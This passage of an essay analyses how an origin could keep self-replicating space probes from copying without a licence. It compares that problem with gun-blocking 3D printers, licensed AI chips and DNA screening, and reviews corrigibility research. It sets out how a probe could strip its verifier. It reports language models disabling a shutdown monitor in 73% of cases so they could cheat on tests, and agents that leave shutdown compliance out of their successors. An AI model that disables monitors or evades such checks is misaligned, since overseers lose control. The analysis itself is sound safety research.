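A program can depend on its own code in a similar way. Suppose the bytes of a program add up to 9,000 and a later calculation needs the number 20. Instead of storing the 20, the programmer can have the program add up its bytes and subtract 8,980. If someone changes an instruction and the sum rises to 9,005, the later calculation uses 25 and goes wrong. The program never reports the change, so there is no alarm to switch off. A self-decrypting program goes further by computing the key for each passage from the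 bytes of the previous one, so a change in one passage makes the next decrypt to noise.

Both methods are good at catching accidental changes. A pirate can defeat the first by running the original program once, noting the 20, and writing that number into an altered copy. If there are thousands of such numbers, the pirate can keep an untouched copy for the program to add up while the computer runs the altered one. A self-decrypting program has the same weakness as a blueprint that P decrypts one passage at a time, because the pirate can record each passage as it is decrypted.

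### Genes that overlap

The best measurements come from biology. A cell reads DNA three letters at a time, so the same stretch can encode two proteins if the cell starts reading one of them a letter later. In the sequence GCTTAC, reading from the first letter gives GCT, which stands for the amino acid alanine, and reading from the second gives CTT, which stands for leucine. Changing the first T to G turns GCT into GCG, which still stands for alanine, but it also turns CTT into CGT, which stands for arginine. A change that is harmless to one protein can therefore damage the other.

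Gene overlaps are common in viruses. Some researchers were so puzzled by the overlaps in the virus ΦX174 that they took them as evidence of extraterrestrial engineering, according to *Engineering gene overlaps to sustain genetic constructs in vivo*.

In *Generative Models for Synthetic Biology*, Blazejewski (2020) describes how he, Hsing-I Ho and Harris Wang designed such overlaps by computer, in work first published in 2019. They combined two *E. coli* genes, *ilvA* and *acpP*. The cell uses *ilvA* to help make the amino acid isoleucine and can do without the gene if its food supplies isoleucine, but *acpP* is essential. After removing the natural copies of both genes, the team replaced each of 30 three-letter words in *ilvA* with all 64 possible words. About one change in eight slowed growth more than tenfold. In a control strain that also had an ordinary copy of *acpP*, almost none of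 the changes did harm. An origin would likewise have to make sure that P had no second source of whatever function the verifier supported.

The team also placed a toxin gene inside *ilvA*, so that bacteria without the antidote would die if they picked up *ilvA*. This cut the spread of *ilvA* to other bacteria by a factor of more than 2,700. The recipients that survived still could not make isoleucine, and those the team examined had mutations where the two genes overlap, which had disabled both the toxin and *ilvA*.

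In *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes*, Chlebek, Leonard and colleagues (2023) tested how long such protection lasts. They put the gene for a different toxin inside *ilvA* in a soil bacterium and grew ten separate lines without isoleucine, so the cells needed *ilvA* to live. The bacteria also made an antidote, but the toxin was still a burden, so mutants without it had an advantage. When the food contained isoleucine, at least a tenth of the cells in a line could resist the toxin after about 22 generations on average. Three of the ten lines grown without it still had almost no resistant cells after 132 generations.

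The protection eventually failed in the other seven lines. Chlebek and colleagues sequenced one colony from each of the ten and found that three colonies had deleted the toxin gene. Those colonies survived the deletion because the toxin gene overlapped only the end of *ilvA*, and the bacterium can make isoleucine without that end, although it grows more slowly. In the other seven colonies the toxin still worked, but mutations had reduced its production. A verifier might weaken in the same way if a probe could loosen the check without losing the function attached to it.

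Overlapping genes are also hard to design. Blazejewski's team made 7,500 designs for another pair of genes and confirmed six in which both worked. *Engineering Overlapping Genes in Bacteria* (Leonard, Chlebek and colleagues, 2023) describes 130,000 computer-generated designs for a further pair. The team tested each gene separately in 2,000 of them and found 14 that scored well for both. *Applications of synthetic biology in biomedicine* reports on a newer method, STABLES, which uses AI to help fuse a gene to an essential one.

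This work aims to make a gene hard to lose by mutation, but it does little to stop someone who knows what the genes do. A biologist could separate *ilvA* from *acpP* by giving each its own stretch of DNA, as in natural *E. coli*.

### A verifier that times the furnace

Suppose the engine of a new probe needs a metal chamber that P's furnace hardens in eight stages. Each stage lasts a particular whole number of minutes below 256. The furnace's memory does not hold the right times t₁, …, t₈. It holds disguised numbers u₁, …, u₈, and the verifier supplies eight more, v₁, …, v₈, after it accepts a licence. The furnace adds them and subtracts 256 if the sum is 256 or more:

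tᵢ = (uᵢ + vᵢ) mod 256

If the first stage should last 90 minutes, the stored number might be 145 and the verifier's number 201. They add up to 346, and subtracting 256 leaves 90. A furnace with no verifier adds nothing and heats the metal for 145 minutes. Other jobs, such as growing and repairing the factory, use ordinary timings because they need no licence.

A child that left P without a verifier could still fly, because P made its engine with the right timings. But it could not make good engines for its own children, so the line would end there. Suppose each stage tolerates an error of five minutes either way, which makes 11 of the 256 possible times acceptable. Eight random times would all be acceptable with probability

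(11/256)⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹

or about one in 86 billion. If the verifier itself failed once in 100,000 copies, a failure that also happened to give usable timings would occur about once in 9 × 10¹⁵ copies, far better than the target.

This protects the eight numbers but not the decision to release them. A fault could make the verifier skip the signature check and still send v₁ to v₈, and the engine would be built correctly. To make the timings depend on the check, the origin would have to put the numbers in the licence or derive them from its signature. The timings would then be a small encrypted part of the blueprint, and P could keep them after decrypting them once, as with any encrypted blueprint.

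P can deliberately remove the check with little more than a clock. It can time the eight stages while the furnace makes the chamber for P1, then build P2 with no verifier and an ordinary furnace that has those times stored in its memory.

Before the first licence arrives, P would have to find the timings by experiment. Trying every eleventh minute takes 24 trials per stage. If P can tell after each stage whether the metal is right, it needs at most 8 × 24 = 192 trials, or about six months at one trial a day. If P can tell only from the finished chamber whether all eight times were right, it may need 24⁸ trials, or about 110 billion, which would take about 300 million years at the same rate.

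Knowledge of metals would shorten the longer search. *Latch-Based Logic Locking* (2020) describes a similar shortcut for chips: an attacker who knows roughly how fast the chip runs can rule out keys that would break its timing. If P's metallurgy narrowed each stage to a range of 33 minutes, three settings per stage would cover that range, and the search would take at most 3⁸ = 6,561 trials, or 18 years.

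### How costly would a redesign be?

Building the check into essential parts makes the probe harder to redesign, because it has to replace every function that depends on the verifier. If the check affects n functions and each has m plausible replacements, the search takes about nm trials when the probe can test the functions separately, and up to mⁿ when it can test only the whole machine. The origin would therefore want faults that show up only when the whole machine is tested. Engineers usually want the opposite, because a machine that has to repair itself must be able to trace a fault to one part.

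Nobody has measured how much work it would take to remove such a check from anything like a probe. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) proposes a measure for chips that would also suit probes, the probability that an attacker restores useful function after removing or bypassing the protection. Researchers could build versions of a small automated factory with a check built into one, two, four or eight of its functions. They could then give each version, along with a working example, to engineers or AI agents and time how long they take to remove the check. If the time grew in proportion to the number of functions, P could probably finish well within the 500 years it needs to build a probe. If each added function multiplied the time, a modest number of functions might be enough to stop it.

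Results from Efe and colleagues give a first hint of what it costs to recover a circuit's design. With one AI model, recovering a readable design cost about $0.64 for a circuit of 105 gates and $25 for one of 20,794, though they used an earlier version of their method for the larger circuit. The cost rose about fortyfold for a circuit about 200 times as large. But those circuits had no check built throughout them to make redesign harder, and a furnace takes far longer to test than a circuit.

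P can also replace the parts that contain the check with new ones that do the same job without it, so getting rid of the check never has to take more work than designing those parts from scratch.

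## Machines today that must carry a check

Most people who own machines on Earth cannot rebuild them as a self-replicating probe can rebuild itself, so a compulsory check might work better on these machines. If the argument about probes is right, the check would work only against people who cannot build the machine without it. 3D printers, advanced AI chips and benchtop DNA synthesisers are test cases because lawmakers have required or considered checks for all three.

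### Printers that refuse to make guns

A 3D printer builds objects in layers from a digital design. Some people use one to make guns without serial numbers, which are hard for police to trace. The number of privately made guns recovered in crimes rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to federal figures cited in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns* (Lieb, 2026). The figures do not show how many of these guns were 3D-printed.

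In May 2026, New York passed the first law requiring 3D printers to check for guns, as part of its state budget. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines the required "blocking technology" as technology that lets a job start only after an algorithm has examined the design file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Its definition of a printer includes machines that cut objects out of solid material.

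The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bans selling or delivering a printer without the block. A member of the gun industry who breaks the ban owes $5,000 per product. The attorney general can ask a court to stop any seller, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A buyer with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence may buy an unblocked printer, but only after the attorney general has verified both licences and authorised the sale in writing.

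None of this applies yet. A working group must meet within 90 days of the law taking effect and recommend standards within another year. The state then has nine months to write rules, and the ban starts a year after that, so this could take about three years. If the group finds that blocking is not feasible, the state does not have to write rules until the group reverses that finding.

California's governor signed a similar law, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026. According to its full text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the law will ban the sale of printers without blocking technology only if ASTM International, which publishes industrial standards, first publishes a standard for the technology that shows it is feasible. The state's Department of Justice must begin checking for that standard every quarter by July 2027. Once it finds one, it has 24 months to publish its own requirements,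 and the ban starts a year later. If no standard exists by 1 July 2029, the department can stop looking. The ban could therefore start as late as 2032, or never. According to Morales's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026), ASTM had still not written the standard in October.

Printers used only for making film and theatre props are exempt, and people can keep the printers they already own. The law does not specify a penalty. An earlier version was tougher. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis, *AB 2047* (2026), describes a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and a misdemeanour for disabling the block to make guns. The summaries of earlier drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) also include a fixed starting date of December 2029. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* describes how amendments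 replaced the fixed deadlines with the wait for ASTM.

Supporters argue that cheap printers let people who may not buy a gun make one at home. Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), a statement by the gun safety group that sponsored the California bill, mentions an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. The block can be useful without stopping everyone. Barros Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, explains that its proponents are betting on the added difficulty, because most would-be gun makers may give up if their printer won't print the parts.

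This is a good argument, so the claim about who a check binds is too strong. A check also binds people who could build the machine without it but don't bother to.

### What the printer can recognise

The block has to recognise a gun part, which is harder than checking a signature. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says that most printers receive only a long list of small movements, such as moving the nozzle while pushing out plastic. The list for one simple rectangular part ran to 173,490 lines. Many printers have too little computing power to work out the finished shape from such a list. EFF therefore expects many manufacturers to restrict their printers to instructions from one program, which would examine the design and sign the instructions cryptographically. Such a printer would need a signature for every job, much as P needs one for every copy.

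The signature would show that the program had approved the design, but the program could be wrong. EFF points out that people can alter a design slightly, or print an incomplete part and finish it by hand. A stricter algorithm would also reject more harmless objects. EFF's Rory Mir told Lieb that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. An employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, told Lieb that the technology was mature and ready for the job. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing supports both laws but predicted that they would not work.

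The June version of the California bill barred the state from demanding a perfect detection rate from the gun-detection algorithm. That is reasonable for guns, because blocking nine in ten still prevents most of the harm. An origin can't tolerate any misses, because the descendants of one unverified probe could outnumber all the copies the check prevented.

### Printers that print printers

People can also avoid the block by building their own printer, which EFF notes they can do with widely available equipment. Both laws restrict sales, and building a printer for personal use involves no sale. Owners can also replace a printer's firmware, the program on its control board, with an open-source version that anyone can edit. EFF objected that California's proposed misdemeanour would in effect criminalise such firmware, but the final law does not include that offence.

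Some 3D printers can even make parts for new printers. According to RepRap's *About*, a RepRap printer can make 70% of its own parts, and the first complete working child printer dates from 29 May 2008. The printer cannot make its chips or motors. It also cannot make its hot nozzle because, as Sitaker explains, the nozzle has to stay solid at a temperature that melts the plastic passing through it. People also have to assemble the parts.

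RepRap therefore depends on supplied parts, but this does not limit its numbers much. The designers chose the remaining parts to be cheap and available worldwide, so that the machine would be easy to reproduce. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimates that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. A supplier can enforce a check only by building it into a part or withholding the part, and an ordinary control board runs whatever firmware its owner installs.

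A printer with the block could help make one without it. The laws require it to refuse only gun parts, so it would print a bracket for another printer without anyone tampering with it. Its owner could buy the other parts and install open-source firmware on the new printer.

RepRap's designers, Jones and colleagues, also had a reason not to restrict copying. They compare the machine to a flower, which gives away its genetic information freely, and argue that the flower would reproduce less if a mutation made it demand payment for each copy. For the same reason, they published the whole design under a free licence. A printer that needed permission before helping to make another would have a similar handicap, as would a probe that had to wait for a licence.

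### Chips that stop without a licence

Advanced AI chips perform the calculations needed to train and run large AI models. Export controls can stop a sale, but they have no hold on a chip that smugglers have already moved. In 2024 James Petrie described a remedy called offline licensing, in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed similar operating licences that year in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Such a scheme could work like this:

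1. The regulator signs a licence for one particular chip and a limited amount of use.
2. The chip checks the signature and the serial number, as P's verifier does.
3. The chip counts its work against the allowance.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another licence.

Petrie thought that some existing chips could receive this system through a firmware update. Those chips would have to reject firmware that the manufacturer had not signed and block older versions. Otherwise an owner could reinstall the firmware from before the update.

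Licences of this kind still appear to be only a proposal as of late 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require only a way to verify where exported chips are. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, publicly opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers could exploit them.

The proposal relies on the small number of companies that can make such chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. A buyer with 10,000 chips cannot use them to manufacture one more. Physical attacks have already extracted keys from server processors, and similar attacks might free a chip from its licence, but the attacker would have to repeat the work on every other chip. Petrie thought this would be difficult for thousands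 of chips. A flaw in the firmware would be more serious, because it could free all the chips at once.

A licence would bind the buyers of these chips but not the companies that make them. Only the law would stop a designer from leaving the check out of its next chip. Huawei already designs AI chips that the Chinese company SMIC makes with older equipment, and an American rule would not put a check in those chips.

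### DNA synthesisers on a laboratory bench

A DNA synthesiser makes strands of DNA from a sequence that the user types in. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, many of which compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, such as the genes of certain viruses and toxins. A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make DNA itself, so no company screens the sequence. The screening then has to happen in the machine or on a server that the machine contacts before it starts.

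Some manufacturers have built such screening into their machines. A US government framework published in 2024 asked this of every manufacturer that wanted to sell to federally funded researchers. An executive order in May 2025 called for a revision of the framework. The original version would have reduced the shortest stretch of DNA to be screened from 200 letters to 50, because a user can make a long gene in short pieces and join them afterwards. SecureDNA, a free screening service, accepts signed tokens, similar to an origin's licences, that let an approved laboratory make particular sequences it would otherwise block.

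Building a synthesiser without screening takes more skill than building a 3D printer but much less than making an AI chip. The standard chemistry dates from the early 1980s, and older machines without screening still exist. POSaM, an open-source design published in 2004, uses an inkjet print head to deposit the chemicals. A competent small laboratory could probably build something similar, though it would still have to buy the chemicals. Newer machines often use engineered enzymes from the manufacturer, which could refuse to supply a customer who had removed the screening.

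A synthesiser can do little to build another synthesiser. It can produce genes for the enzymes that some synthesisers use, but not pumps or electronics. However, what it makes may copy itself. If someone uses synthetic DNA to create a working virus, the virus can multiply in living cells without the synthesiser, and nothing screens its descendants. A single screening failure is therefore more dangerous than a printer's failure to recognise one gun.

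### Who can build the machine

The table sets these machines beside a probe like P.

| Machine | Who could build one without the check | How far it helps to build another | What law adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printer | A hobbyist with parts from a shop | It prints many of the parts | Limits on selling unblocked printers; punishment for making illegal guns |
| DNA synthesiser | A skilled small laboratory | It can make genes for some enzymes | Conditions on manufacturers and publicly funded buyers |
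| Advanced AI chip | A few companies with a worldwide supply chain | It helps engineers with design work | Control over those companies and their exports |
| Probe | Any probe with a complete factory | It makes the whole machine | Little, unless someone nearby can enforce it |

A compulsory check is hardest to avoid when only a few companies can make the machine, because a government can inspect and fine them. Where anyone can build it, the government has to rely on making the check inconvenient to avoid and on punishing people for what they do with the machine. Barros Farrar notes, for example, that New York makes it a felony to manufacture an untraceable gun, and that law applies whichever printer the person used.

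P belongs beyond the 3D printer on this scale. A RepRap still needs a shop and a person to assemble it, while P's factory replaces both. P also faces less friction, because leaving out a separate verifier saves work. An origin could move P closer to the AI chip by supplying a part that P can neither make nor replace.

The comparison is weak in some respects. New York and California have not begun to enforce their bans, so there is no evidence yet on how many people will evade the block. A printer or synthesiser checks what it is about to make, and an AI chip would check whether it may continue to run, but none of these checks limits how many machines of the same kind exist, which is the purpose of a probe's licence. People who get round these checks want a gun, a dangerous virus or more computing power, whereas a probe might be able to build an unverified copy but have no reason to do so.

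## Whether the probe would keep the check, and who else could enforce it

A probe that is able to build an unverified copy may not want to, and this gives the origin a dilemma. If a probe wants to obey the origin, it will wait for a licence with or without a verifier. If it doesn't want to obey, it will use its factory to get rid of the verifier. Either way, the verifier seems to make no difference. (A probe "wants" something here only in the sense that its goals lead it to choose one action over another.)

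The dilemma is a good reason not to rely on a verifier alone, but both halves of it are too strong.

### What signatures do for a willing probe

Even a probe that obeys the origin needs a way to identify the origin's orders. Anyone with a powerful transmitter could send P a message permitting it to copy itself. Without signatures, the more reliably a probe obeyed orders, the easier it would be to hijack.

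*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) draws this distinction when it defines a correctable AI system as one with no incentive to avoid changes that arrive through designated channels. In one experiment, a simulated agent crosses a grid with two kinds of tile that may send it a shutdown order, and it can press buttons to disable either kind. Only one kind is a designated channel, so the agent should leave that kind working and disable the other. Hudson's agent usually did so, while agents with standard training almost never did. For a probe light years from home, a valid signature would mark a channel as designated.

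Signatures also catch honest mistakes. Suppose P1 misreads a licence for another probe and tells P that the origin has allowed P a third child. P asks for the licence, sees that it has another probe's serial number, and does not build the third child.

A probe's willingness to obey in turn makes accidents less dangerous. If a faulty constructor leaves the verifier out of P2, but P2 still aims to obey, it can build a verifier or wait. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls for this tendency in AI systems, which should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. An accident would then have to damage both the goals and the verifier to be dangerous, though a single error in the blueprint might do that.

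### Unwilling probes and drifting aims

A verifier can restrain an unwilling probe that isn't clever enough to remove it. Ellery wants a similar balance, an AI capable enough to run a self-replicating probe but limited in its power to do harm. This is hard to achieve because a probe that can repair its own factory can probably disconnect a circuit too. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", since it may find a way around its limits that its makers missed, and P would have centuries to look for one.

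A probe that only slightly prefers to have an extra child is easier to manage, because it might not want one enough to spend ten years redesigning its furnace. A check in essential parts could restrain such a probe, much as a block on 3D printers deters people who can't be bothered to build their own. But one extra child can lead to many descendants, so a probe that cares about distant consequences might think the ten years worth spending.

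A probe's goals may also drift. Suppose they shift by 1% during its life, and it passes the new goals to its children. After 36 generations, enough to reach every star in the galaxy, only about 70% of the original goals would remain (0.99³⁶ ≈ 0.70). The origin could stop these changes from adding up by putting the goals in the signed blueprint, so that every child starts with the original ones. Goals could then drift only within a single probe's lifetime. A verifier helps against that drift because a probe without one can start an unlicensed copy as soon as its goals lapse, whereas a probe that needs decades to remove its verifier may return to its original goals before it finishes.

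### A parent that will not pay for the check

A probe can obey the origin and still have no reason to build probes that also obey it. Soares and colleagues found this problem in a simple model of an AI agent with a shutdown button. One of their requirements is that the agent should create other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.

They examined their own variation on a method of Stuart Armstrong's, which tries to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Let N be the value of the agent's ordinary work and S a score for how well it shuts down. The agent's overall score is

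N, if nobody presses the button

S + f, if somebody does

where f = (expected N without a press) − (expected S with a press). The agent calculates f separately for each action it considers. Since f makes the two cases equally good, the agent gains nothing by preventing a press or causing one.

Now suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, an example from Soares and colleagues. Making the machinery obey the button takes a little extra work. With some illustrative numbers:

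| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| N without a press | 99 | 100 |
| S with a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| f | 99 | 1,100 |
| S + f with a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent chooses machinery that ignores the button, because f compensates it for the 1,000 points it loses. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will not give up any utility, however little, to pass on its shutdown behaviour. If the origin's refusal of a licence replaced the button, a probe with such goals would leave out its child's verifier to save a gram of metal. Telling the probe to put passing on the check above everything else could cause the opposite problem, because it might waste a great deal of effort verifying its children over and over. Armstrong's original method avoids the problem with the machinery, but Soares and colleagues note that it makes agents act as if they held false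 beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

Hudson has a possible solution. It first lets the agent refuse any change to its goals at no cost, so the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking changes. It then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus, δ, if the agent accepts:

reward = (value of the action if the agent refuses changes) + (δ if it accepts them)

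The agent therefore does the same work as before but prefers to accept changes. To extend this to later generations, Hudson also lets the agent refuse changes to any agents it creates, and penalizes it for creating an uncorrectable one. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain from creating one.

Hudson's proof assumes a known list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents. P's designers would have to write that list, so they would need to recognise every series of factory jobs that ends in a probe without the right goals. Soares and colleagues distrust penalties in general, because an agent that still wants the forbidden result will look for a way to get it that the penalty doesn't cover.

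The method has had some success with language models. Hudson gave three of them programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. Models whose goal was simply to pass the tests disabled the monitor in 73% of cases, while models with the transformed goal did so in 1%. But no agent in Hudson's experiments built another agent.

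*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five ranked goals, with deference to humans first and the task last. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. Nayebi derives an upper limit on the probability of failure, which also covers agents that create other agents. In the simplest case, where the agent makes a single decision, the limit is proportional to the errors in its learning and planning. An origin that can tolerate only one failure in ten trillion copies would therefore need those errors to be extremely small.

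### Trusting a successor

Even a parent probe that wants its child to obey has to establish that it will. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve building very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. These agents act on logical proofs, which creates a difficulty.

Suppose P acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that an action respects the licence rule, and it wants P1 to work in the same way. P cannot foresee everything P1 will do, so it has to reason in general terms:

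1. P1 will do only what it has proved to be safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. Therefore whatever P1 does will be safe.

P cannot prove the second step. Write □X for "the axioms prove X". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the axioms prove □X → X, they also prove X. If P could prove □X → X for every statement X, it could therefore prove every statement, including false ones. P could safely trust a child that used weaker axioms, but that child's own children would need still weaker ones, and so on. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle in some cases, but left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

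Proof is appealing because its risks need not add up from copy to copy, as independent risks do. If the only risk is a 1% chance that the shared axioms are wrong, the total risk is 1% whether there is one copy or 100 billion. Yudkowsky gives this as a reason to use something like proof when an AI modifies itself, at least inside the predictable environment of a computer chip. A factory is less predictable, so even after proving that P1's program is safe, P might connect the verifier badly.

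*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It sketches a proof that a certain idealised agent, which chooses its whole plan of action in advance, never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof assumes that two plans with the same outward behaviour are equally good. This assumption fails for a verifier, which takes material and time to build. If P is sure that P1 would wait for licences even without a verifier, P may therefore have a reason to leave it out. The origin could give P a reason to keep the verifier by explaining that such trust is sometimes mistaken.

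### Would wise humans keep to the rule?

Wiley has more confidence in the probes' own judgement, since he trusts intelligent ones to notice harmful offspring. He tests any fear about probes by imagining wise humans in their place.

An unverified child is hard to recognize because it may work perfectly and behave like any other probe until it makes its first unlicensed copy. By then it has reached another star, where its parent can't inspect it. If the parent's own goals have changed, it may also accept a child that shares them.

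Another part of Wiley's paper counts against his test. The physicist Geoffrey Landis had modelled a galaxy in which each colony has a one-in-three chance of being the kind that founds new colonies, and the rest never do. In Landis's model, expansion can stop for good once non-expanding colonies surround all the others. Wiley calls it absurd to assume that a colony would keep the same motives for ever, and adds a small chance that any colony changes its mind. However small the chance, expansion then resumes and eventually reaches every star. Wiley also expects advanced civilisations to consist of computerised minds that explore and colonise in the same ships, so his probes are much like his colonies. If colonies change their minds over millions of years, probes that have obeyed the licence rule may change theirs too, and one change of mind could be enough to restart the copying.

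### The licence as a mark

Licensed probes could enforce the limit by refusing to help unlicensed ones or by destroying them. Refusing help would do little harm to a probe that can make all its own parts, but it would matter if probes needed supplied parts and only licensed probes had them. Destroying unlicensed probes would work better, but the licensed probes would have to know which ones to attack.

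Other probes could not identify an unverified copy by its appearance. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong suggest that a probe could treat another as one of its own kind if their designs are similar enough. An unverified copy would pass this test, because it may differ from a licensed probe by only one small part.

An unforgeable licence is a much better mark, because an unverified copy cannot make one. The copy could carry a duplicate of its parent's licence, whose signature would still be valid, but the origin can counter this by having each licence name the child's destination. Suppose L1 permits P1 to work at one particular star. An unverified copy that presents L1 anywhere else is in the wrong place. If it goes to the same star, a guard there will find two probes with the same licence.

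The guards therefore only have to count probes and compare them with licences, without knowing whether each probe has a verifier. This helps because Nayebi proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary agent will ever become uncorrectable after someone has tampered with it, although a check over a fixed period is possible. Signatures could limit the number of probes in this way even if every constructor ignored them, as long as the guards were willing and strong enough. In Wellons's minefield, mines that inspected their neighbours could likewise have attacked one that ignored the shutdown command.

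### Chasing the front

The guards also have to reach the unlicensed probes. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that mutant probes might prey on normal ones and so halt the exploration of the galaxy. Wiley replies that predators on Earth catch their prey partly because the prey rest and do not all flee outwards from one point at top speed. Probes do pause to copy themselves, but their pursuers must pause too. Pursuers that copied themselves less often could move faster, but there would then be too few to catch the probes in every direction.

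The same reasoning applies when the pursuers are police and the fugitives are unverified probes. Suppose the police set out from a star h light years from the first unverified copy, τ years after it appeared. Both groups spread outwards as discs, the police at average speed u and the fugitives at v. The police disc covers the other one after t years, when

ut = h + v(t + τ), so t = (h + vτ)/(u − v)

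If u is no greater than v, this never happens.

If the fugitives advance five light years every 1,000 years, spending half that time on travel and half on building, police that build twice as fast need 750 years to cover the same distance. If the police start 1,000 light years away and the news takes 1,000 years to reach them, they need about 600,000 years to cover the whole outbreak. By then the fugitives will have spread over a radius of 3,000 light years. That region contains about 360 million stars if the galaxy's 100 billion stars lie evenly across a disc 100,000 light years wide.

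Police that had to wait for a licence from home before every copy could not contain the fugitives. At 1,000 light years from the origin, the police would advance at only a third of the fugitives' speed. Fugitives that started at the edge of licensed space could keep up with it as it expanded and still spread sideways along it at a speed of √(v² − u²). The licensed probes would slow further as they moved outward, and the fugitives would have surrounded them by the time they were about 2,200 light years out. An origin could avoid this by letting its police copy themselves without waiting for a licence, but it introduced licences because it feared machines that could copy themselves that way.

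Wiley concedes that predators could confine an expanding population if they arose in enough places around it. The origin would have to station such predators in advance, as guards. A guard at every settled star could contain an outbreak that began among those stars. But if the origin wants one probe per star, nearly every new copy is headed to a star that has no guard yet. The origin could send probes in pairs so that each has a guard from the start, but a faulty factory might build both with the same defect.

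### Police that live on their prey

Guards that had to feed on unlicensed probes would be unlikely to eliminate them. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated probes that eat other probes across a network of 500 stars. Let x be the number of prey at one star and y the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out travel between stars, the equations are

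dx/dt = bx(1 − x/K) − cxy

dy/dt = exy − my

Prey multiply at rate b until their number approaches K, the most the star can support. Predators destroy prey at a rate that depends on c. They multiply at a rate that depends on e and how many prey they find, and die at rate m.

The predator population is steady when x = m/e. Forgan's main runs used b = 0.6, K = 20, c = 1.33, e = 1 and m = 1, with time in millions of years. The prey at each star then settle at about 1,000, though the star could support 20,000. The predators cannot wipe out the prey because they starve when prey become scarce. In some other runs the numbers kept rising and falling, but many prey always survived. Forgan concluded that predators would not reduce the population enough to explain why nobody has seen a probe. The equations may make prey a little too hard to kill off, since they allow a population to recover from a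 tiny fraction of one probe.

Chen, Ni and Ong add a term ay to the predators' growth, because a mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids. If a is greater than m, the predators multiply even without prey and eventually drive the prey to extinction. Predators used as police would get rid of the unverified probes, but would then fill the galaxy themselves.

The origin would do better with guards that mine what they need but do not multiply. If a star has a fixed number of guards, G (again in thousands), then by the equation for prey, the prey die out whenever cG is greater than b. For probes like P, an unverified line that doubles every 1,000 years will shrink if each probe has less than an even chance of surviving that long. So one guard per star is enough if it can find and destroy an intruder within about 1,400 years on average. The guard needs a licence only for its own replacement,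 so a long wait for messages from home matters less.

Such guards would also meet probes from other civilisations, which would have no licence from the origin. Forgan doubts that a ban on self-replicating probes could hold across the galaxy, because even one civilisation is rarely united and a few individuals might build a probe illegally. A missing licence would not show whether a probe was a runaway copy or a peaceful visitor. Ellery notes that civilisations that know nothing of each other's intentions already have a reason to strike first, at least in a simple game-theoretic model. Guards that destroyed every unlicensed probe would give those civilisations another reason to strike first.
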